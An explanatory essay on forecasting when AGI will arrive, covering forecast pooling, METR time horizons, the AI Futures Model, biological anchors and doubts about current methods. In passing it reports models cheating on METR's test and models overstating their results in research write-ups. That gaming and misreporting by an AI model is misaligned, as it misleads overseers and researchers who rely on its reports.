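| Metaculus users | one system passes four tests | second half of 2026 | points and reputation | about 75% |

Suppose that two people study all this and then forecast the running question itself. One says 15% and the other 70%. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average, 42.5%. Another is the geometric mean of odds:

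1. Convert each probability to odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen: 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.18 and 0.70 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.33.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root, which gives about 0.64.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.64 ÷ 1.64 ≈ 39%.

The two methods nearly agree here, but they can differ greatly when someone gives a very small chance. Adamczewski compares the pair 1% and 10% with the pair 0.1% and 10%. The average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons, and a weakness if they were overconfident. A single forecast of exactly zero also makes the geometric mean zero. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean on the researcher survey, because for nearly every year many of the researchers' fitted forecasts were practically 0%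 or 100%.

Pooling forecasts works best when people's errors are independent and partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors they share. If asking for a probability instead of a year makes everyone's date later, averaging a thousand such answers gives a precise figure that is still too late. People also copy each other. A forecaster who averages her own view with those of four friends who all read Metaculus may be counting Metaculus four times.

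Even a well-made average can hide important disagreement. Adamczewski found that one large group of researchers put the probability that machines will be able to do every job by 2100 near 0%, while another put it near 100%. The mean lies between the two, at a probability that few researchers gave.

The two invented forecasters might be in the same position. Suppose they both think that AGI by the end of 2036 is 80% likely if, by 2030, AI can learn a job from experience as a new employee does, and 10% likely if it can't. Then they disagree only about whether AI will learn that way by 2030. The one who said 15% gives it about a 7% chance, and the one who said 70% gives it about 86%. Someone who knows only the pooled 39% can't tell where they disagree, or that the forecast should move to 80% or 10% by 2030. It would be more useful to ask the pair why they differ about learning, and to pool their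 answers only if neither can persuade the other.

The forecaster starts from the 15% given by LEAP, whose question is closest to hers. The researchers' answers fall on either side of that figure, and both their questions set a harder standard than hers by including physical work. She raises her estimate to 20% because a panel may take time to agree that AGI exists, the newest researcher survey gives earlier dates than the 2023 one, and experts have lately underestimated AI. Her range is 10% to 40%. The upper end allows for the possibility that the Metaculus crowd is nearer the truth than the panel.

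She doesn't average the 20% with her earlier 5%. She deliberately left what today's systems can do out of the 5%, whereas LEAP's experts could consider both those systems and the seventy years of failure. But moving from 5% to 20% multiplies the odds by almost five, from 1:19 to 1:4. That relies heavily on other people's judgement of current AI, which she can test by looking at how fast the systems are improving.

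## Extrapolating trends and using models of AI progress

The forecaster's 20% relies on what other people think of current AI. To test it, she can look at how fast AI is improving and work out when it would reach a given level. She needs a measure of ability, its value today, the time it takes to double and the value it has to reach:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(value needed ÷ value today)

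If a measure of AI progress stands at 4, doubles every six months and has to reach 64, it needs four more doublings, which take two years. Any of these inputs could be wrong. Growth could also speed up or slow down, and a system that reaches 64 may still be unable to do what the forecaster cares about.

### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group has over a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

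METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *H*, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. It is a quarter of *H* if *b* is 1, and about a tenth of *H* if *b* is 0.6. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could therefore have an 80% horizon of three hours or just over one hour, depending on *b*.

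The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024, but the estimated rate depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Ten doublings would take 1,090 days at the old estimate and 890 at the new one, so revising the tasks made the projected date more than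 six months earlier.

The recent pace of AI progress may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share cannot keep growing for long.

### Running out of hard tasks

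METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its test includes tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, but the best models soon caught up. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans almost four doublings. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take people.

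In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports that by October the strongest models were exceeding the test's range or cheating on it. In November, METR still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration early in the year was real or a statistical artefact.

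### From test tasks to real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job. METR's task times are close to what a new hire who doesn't know the project would take, and most real work is messier than its tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

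Errors in the human timings matter less than Witkin suggests. If every timing were double the true value, the doubling time would stay the same and any projected date would be one doubling time later. His complaint about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer, because AI might improve quickly on tidy problems and slowly on others, and we would need evidence from real work to find out.

Two AI companies have begun to publish some. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

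| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on real research tasks to argue that the famous graphs of AI progress mislead. At an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon on these tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's test give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply.

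A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A growing gap would matter much more than a large one, and the evidence on whether it is growing is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons on random internal tasks are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and finds no rapid growth in the gap. OpenAI's table also gives little sign of rapid growth. Logistic curves fitted to its figures imply that the length of task AI could do at a given, fairly low success rate doubled every three to five months, close to METR's trend. But AI may be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones, in which case a business that needs 80% reliability would see slower progress than the 50% graph suggests.

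### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, runs a simulation that uses such trends to estimate dates for advances in AI. Its main variable is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. If better methods let a developer get the same result with half the computing power, effective compute has doubled.

The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows how much effective compute that requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate it using three "anchors": time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. They run the model with each anchor and combine the results, giving uplift the most weight.

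The original model's only anchor was the time horizon. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), then 9.3 doublings remained in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. At four months per doubling, they would take 37 months, until about May 2029. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, they would take until autumn 2031.

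The time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder is a guess. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon AIs can handle doubles every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. They now say that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

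They also say people disagree strongly about whether growth in the horizon will accelerate. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 9.3 doublings would take 25 months instead of 37. After 40 months the horizon would be infinite, meaning the AI could do tasks of any length. Steady and accelerating growth can look similar in the early years, so past data may not show which is happening.

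The revenue anchor links the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. In August the best models scored 161 and were gaining about 15 points a year. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The modellers extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder.

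Sales are easier to measure than ability, but they also depend on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers. The growth rate is uncertain too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, whose sales were growing fastest, came to make up more of the total. The modellers expect a slowdown and use five- to sevenfold growth a year.

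### The uplift calculation

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the modellers track the gain, uplift minus one. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median inputs for a simple version that anyone can work through:

1. Uplift in August 2026 is 2x, so the gain is 1.
2. An Automated Coder corresponds to 20x, a gain of 19.
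3. The gain has to double log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 times.
4. Each doubling takes five months, so the total is about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

Changing the inputs gives these results:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Months remaining | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
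| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 20x | 66 | February 2032 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months to the forecast. The modellers prefer this anchor partly because its finishing point is less uncertain than the one for time horizons. The starting point and the doubling time matter much more, and the evidence for both is poor.

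Kokotajlo chose a starting point of 2x by judging how far to trust two sources. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably an underestimate, and Anthropic's staff reported 4x in an April 2026 survey.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The modellers lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

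Employees who always exaggerate the gain by the same factor would not distort its growth rate. But the surveys may not be comparable. The 1.25x was the median of a group chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey. If the earlier figure had been 1.5x, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

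### From Automated Coder to human-level AI

A company with an Automated Coder would have an AI that could replace its programmers, not its lawyers, teachers or accountants. It might even still need human researchers to decide which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Model reaches human-level AI through further steps:

- Automated coding speeds up AI research, even though experiments also need scarce computing power.
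- AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, until a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The modellers call such a system a Superhuman AI Researcher.
- These AI researchers improve AI until it matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the standard that Kokotajlo uses for AGI.

That standard is higher than LEAP's, but LEAP also limits the system's cost and requires it to be on sale.

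The link between faster coding and faster AI progress was mostly theoretical until autumn 2026, when METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that the company's own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, three months after the August update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will reach Kokotajlo's standard for AGI before 2028.

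Readers can't check the main evidence for that change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR had considered and rejected extra computing power as the explanation.

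People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about what follows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain from extra labour, but a shortage could still start to matter later, once AI researchers have more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

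All these forecasts also depend on a political assumption. In August, the modellers said they were forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A five-year government halt to large training runs could change the answer to the running question without proving the model wrong.

### The lesson of biological anchors

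In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published the most influential timeline model of its day. It forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably have to be about as capable as people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra first estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network of that size. She also used other biological comparisons, such as the total computation animal brains have done during evolution. Finally, she projected how quickly spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that much effective compute available.

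Cotra's median was about 2050. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2027*, asks why that now looks too late. He finds that the biological comparisons, which critics had mocked, mattered little because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

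A rough calculation shows how much that one input matters. Suppose that in 2020 AI needed a trillion times more effective compute, or twelve factors of ten:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 22 |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 13 |
| 10.7-fold, with all inputs corrected | 12 |

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something that nobody has built. She acknowledged that she had studied this part of the model least. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on old, easy ones.

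Other people noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. His main concern was the price of computing power, but he also pointed out that little evidence supported the figure for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, wrote that the model was overconfident because it treated important inputs as single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today.

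Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method because he didn't trust the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that no such approach had appeared by 2026 and that Cotra was right to expect fairly smooth, measurable progress. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s either way, because researchers would look for better methods if existing ones were too slow. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, though existing methods were enough to bring the dates forward.

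Alexander can check the growth rates against data, but not yet the predicted date of AGI. He reports that Davidson's later version of the model gives 2030 with corrected inputs, and he takes comfort that this agrees with current opinion. But current opinion could also be wrong, and if AI stalls short of human level, Cotra's 2050 could still be closer to the true date than 2030.

### Allowing for unknown errors

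Cotra's mistake was in an input she had named and could have varied. A model can also leave out a factor that nobody has thought of, and varying the inputs doesn't reveal the omission. Forecasters therefore use their judgement to adjust a model's output.

The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder. Eli Lifland kept his own forecast at 2030 because he expected unknown problems to cause delays. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He again set his forecast later than the new model's, but by less because that model was better tested.

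His colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar correction. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to make such an allowance is to mix the model's forecast with another that doesn't depend on it:

adjusted probability = *w* × model's probability + (1 − *w*) × fallback probability

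Here *w* is the chance that the model is broadly right. Halstead's figures match a *w* of five sixths, with fallback probabilities of 10% by 2030 and 30% by 2035. He didn't say he calculated them this way, but his correction amounts to assuming about a one in six chance that the model is badly wrong.

Lifland and Halstead both moved their forecasts later, but a model can also err by predicting progress that is too slow. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. If METR is right, the model greatly underestimated that chance, and Lifland's defence of 2030 looks weaker than it did in August. METR's own range includes much smaller speed-ups, so its estimate could be wrong instead. An allowance for error should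 therefore widen a forecast on both sides, even when most of the omitted factors that come to mind would cause delays.

### How much agreement is worth

In August, the three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident.

The agreement between the anchors provides some evidence. If the time-horizon anchor were wildly wrong because METR's tasks are unrealistic, there would be no obvious reason for the revenue anchor to give the same date. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three anchors, which also use the same projections of computing power and software progress. The revenue needed for an Automated Coder is a guess, and someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 could easily choose the revenue they expect in 2028.

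The modellers say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

A reader raised a similar suspicion in the comments on Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, suggesting that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's date in advance. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the reader argued, she would have changed other inputs to keep the result respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, since she had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress. The reader answered that her later revision contained about five changes that made the date earlier, none of which simply raised that figure. Neither could prove their point, because a model with many uncertain inputs can support a wide range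 of dates.

Agreement among three estimates is weaker evidence the more they share the same errors. Suppose each estimate is typically wrong by 18 months. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 10 months. If their correlation is 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 17 months, hardly better than a single estimate. The forecaster therefore counts the anchors as little more than one piece of evidence. For a better check, people who disagree with Kokotajlo's group could set the inputs before seeing any results.

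### What the models add for 2036

The models are a reason for the forecaster to raise her 20%. The LEAP survey it is based on closed in May 2026, before METR's work at Anthropic. These trends would also have to slow a great deal for AI to remain far below human level in 2036. But the models mostly forecast progress in coding and AI research, while LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation.

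She first estimates how someone who accepts the November forecasts might answer the running question. Suppose this person gives an 85% chance of sufficiently capable AI by the end of 2036 if nobody slows development, and 30% if governments or companies impose a long slowdown. With a 20% chance of such a slowdown, the overall probability is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74%. A 95% chance that the system is also on sale and cheap enough lowers this to about 70%.

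She then averages the models' 70% with her own 20%. She gives the models a weight of only one fifth because a small group chose most of the inputs, the best evidence is secret and the later steps are untested. This gives 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. A weight of one tenth would give 25%, and one half would give 45%. She adopts 30% as her working figure, with a range of 15% to 50%. She differs from the modellers mainly because she doubts that progress in coding and AI research will carry over to all other office work, so she next has to examine the technical reasons for that doubt.

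## Testing the technical reasons for doubt

To test her doubt about work outside coding and AI research, the forecaster has to say what would hold AI back, look for signs of it in evidence from 2025 and 2026, and decide what evidence would make her drop the idea.

### Current methods may not be enough

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, published a survey of AI researchers. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means building the same kind of model with more data and computing power.

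One reason for this view is that today's models hardly learn from their work. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and those numbers normally stay fixed once customers start using it. The model can read notes from earlier sessions, but doing a job for six months does not make it more skilled. A new accountant improves a lot in that time because she learns which clients send incomplete records and what her manager checks first. Many tasks covered by LEAP's definition depend on such knowledge. Hassabis also lists continual learning and memory among the abilities that AI still lacks.

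Yet Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He agrees with the doubters about what is missing but expects researchers to supply it sooner. The AAAI figure can't show who is right about the timing, because respondents judged whether current approaches would be enough, not how soon researchers would find better ones. If AGI were built in 2029 with one new method, those who answered "very unlikely" would still have been right.

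How much doubt the missing abilities justify depends on how many there are and how often such advances come. Suppose that researchers work on all of them at once, and that each has the same fixed chance of arriving in any year. The chance of having them all within ten years is then:

| Yearly chance of each advance | One missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 7% | 2% |
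| 10% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| 20% | 89% | 80% | 71% |

"We still need two breakthroughs" is therefore consistent with a forecast of either 7% or 80%. The table also treats the advances as independent. If one insight supplied both memory and learning, the chances would be higher.

Developers might also manage without a breakthrough. LEAP's definition concerns the quality and cost of the work, so a system that kept excellent notes would pass if its work was good enough. Notes work well for facts, such as which client wants invoices in euros, but less well for skills, such as playing the violin, which is hard to learn from a book.

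An employer could settle much of this doubt with a six-month trial. The employer would give an AI system a real job and the tools a new employee gets, forbid the developer to retrain it, and count its mistakes each week. If its mistakes fell about as fast as a new employee's, this reason for doubt would no longer hold. If the system were still making its first-week mistakes in month six, the trial would support the doubt.

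### Test scores may overstate usefulness

Tests are tidier than real work, which involves partly stated requirements, undocumented history and colleagues who have to work with the result. AI may therefore be less useful than its test scores suggest.

The best-known evidence comes from a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

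The trial was small, and its margin of error ran from 2% to 39% longer. It tested the tools of early 2025 on people who knew their code so well that they had little to gain. METR later ran a second study with newer tools, from which Kokotajlo's group took its 1.04x to 1.2x speed-up. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time with AI, and those from the first trial took 18% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true gain was larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers had held back some tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI.

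The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the programmers' mistake about it still matters. They thought their tasks had taken 80% of the usual time when the real figure was 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether the Anthropic staff who reported a 4x speed-up made the same mistake, but if they did, the true figure would be about 2.7x.

Customers' spending is evidence against the view that AI does well on tests but badly at work. If that view were right, one would expect forecasters to get the scores right and overestimate sales, but they underestimated revenue for 2025. Cotra, who made a similar error, writes on Planned Obsolescence that it is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people overestimate AI's practical value.

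Revenue shows that AI is useful, but not that it can do whole jobs. Suppose a programmer costs her employer $200,000 a year and AI saves 5% of her time. That time is worth $10,000, so the employer would be willing to pay $5,000 for the AI. With enough such customers, an AI company could become enormous even if its product could never finish a project alone.

The developer trials have a similar limit. They measured how much AI helps a professional, while LEAP's definition depends on whether AI can do the professional's work. A system could double everyone's speed without meeting that definition.

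More direct evidence would come from giving AI a month of ordinary assignments in, say, ten occupations and letting clients judge the results without knowing who did the work. OpenAI's rising success rates on its own researchers' tasks are a start, but they cover only one company and one kind of work. If success rates elsewhere rose as fast, the forecaster would have little reason left to distrust the tests.

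### Adoption and physical work may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them, each of which has its own speed limit. They expect use to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

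Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines, also from 2025, is more about ability. He expected AI to need until about 2045 to do all the work people can do remotely. AI had learned to reason much faster than it had learned other things a remote worker does, such as seeing a long project through. He also doubted that automated researchers could speed up progress much, since their experiments would still need scarce computing power.

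Much of this is irrelevant to the running question, which excludes physical work and is only about whether a qualifying system is on sale. If such a system is on sale in 2036, the answer for that year is yes, even if hospitals take until 2050 to trust it. Someone who expects slow adoption therefore needs another argument to forecast late AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must learn many jobs by doing them in real settings, just as self-driving cars needed years on public roads. If so, slow adoption would also delay improvements in AI's abilities. For example, an insurer that won't let AI handle claims produces no records from which AI could learn to handle them.

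Developers can partly get around this by paying professionals to build practice versions of their work. Erdil's company, Mechanize, makes such simulated workplaces for training AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against the strongest form of Erdil's argument about computing power.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of Kokotajlo's group. Both sides expected AI to reach top marks on most existing benchmarks soon, so high test scores since then do not favour either side. They also agreed that AI might still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and that a strong AGI, if it came in the near future, would not be a normal technology.

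Comparing occupations is a better way to tell which side is right. Millions of programmers use AI every day, while customs brokers, for example, probably use it much less. If AI becomes as good at customs work as at programming before brokers adopt it, then it doesn't need years of practice in each job. If it lags wherever few people use it, then Narayanan and Kapoor have identified a real constraint on AI progress, which would apply to LEAP's long list of occupations.

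### AI may not do original research

Language models learn from what people have already written. Some doubters conclude that the models can recombine known ideas but can't tell which new idea is worth pursuing. This matters for the date of AGI because the fastest forecasts rely on AI taking over AI research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a serious fault in a researcher meant to work unsupervised, because others would build on those results.

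The same month, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported nearly the opposite in *TasteVal*. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which amounts to tenfold growth in ten months, from about a quarter of the experts' best.

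Both results can be true because the tests measured different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model a problem and measured how well it chose experiments to solve it, which is a large part of a researcher's daily work. The models Epoch AI tested had to come up with the central idea themselves. The tests also used different models, so part of the gap may reflect a few months of progress.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that the best agents scored below 20% when they had to replicate whole scientific papers. But the report describes the systems of 2025 and early 2026, and such scores go out of date quickly. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a new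 OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, so the advance was smaller than it looked. Even so, the median expert had expected a score of 33% to take about five years.

Epoch AI's test is hard to repeat. Two newer models did better without fully solving it, but they already had access to the human method. For a clean test, researchers would need to keep a supply of new methods secret and try each new model on them before publishing the methods. If models regularly matched the hidden methods and reported their failures honestly, this reason for doubt would be gone.

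### The Millennium Prize forecast

Mathematics offers a rare case of a doubt that events have already tested. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, fell in the next 25 years. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve one of the others or substantially help to solve it. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* adds the answers of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP:

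| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave a probability of 50% or more, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the most doubtful tenth gave at most 10%, and the most confident tenth gave at least 95%.

LEAP collected the reasons of those who gave low figures. Many thought that a Millennium problem requires new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. Some said that language models could never solve one and that researchers would need an entirely new design. A mathematician on the panel observed that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known methods can solve, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One panellist doubted that training could make AI better than human experts, because training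 depends on problems with answers that someone can reward.

Low forecasters also discounted what company leaders said. In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The president of the Clay Institute said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them.

The base rate of one solution in 25 years suggests a 4% chance per year, and so about an 18% chance of another within five years (1 − 0.96⁵), close to the experts' 20%. Mayland thought even 18% was too high, because the problems had been open for about a century on average before 2025. Seven problems open for a hundred years each make 700 problem-years, with one solution in that time. With six problems left, that gives a 6 in 700 chance of a solution per year, or about 4% in five years.

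### The results of autumn 2026

A year after the survey, AI solved its first Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that they can. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up while its energy stays finite.

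OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. Some looked for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others looked for a counterexample. When about 100 agents solved a related problem for fluids without friction, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

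The agents built on earlier work by mathematicians. Their solution applies an outside force to the fluid, which the official wording allows. According to Scientific American, most experts leave this force out because they assume it makes no difference, but two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had realised it might be the way to make the equations fail. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been pursuing that idea with Anthropic's models for about a year.

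On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of further results at once. Williams (2026) reports 706 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and Häggström (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. One of the results was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

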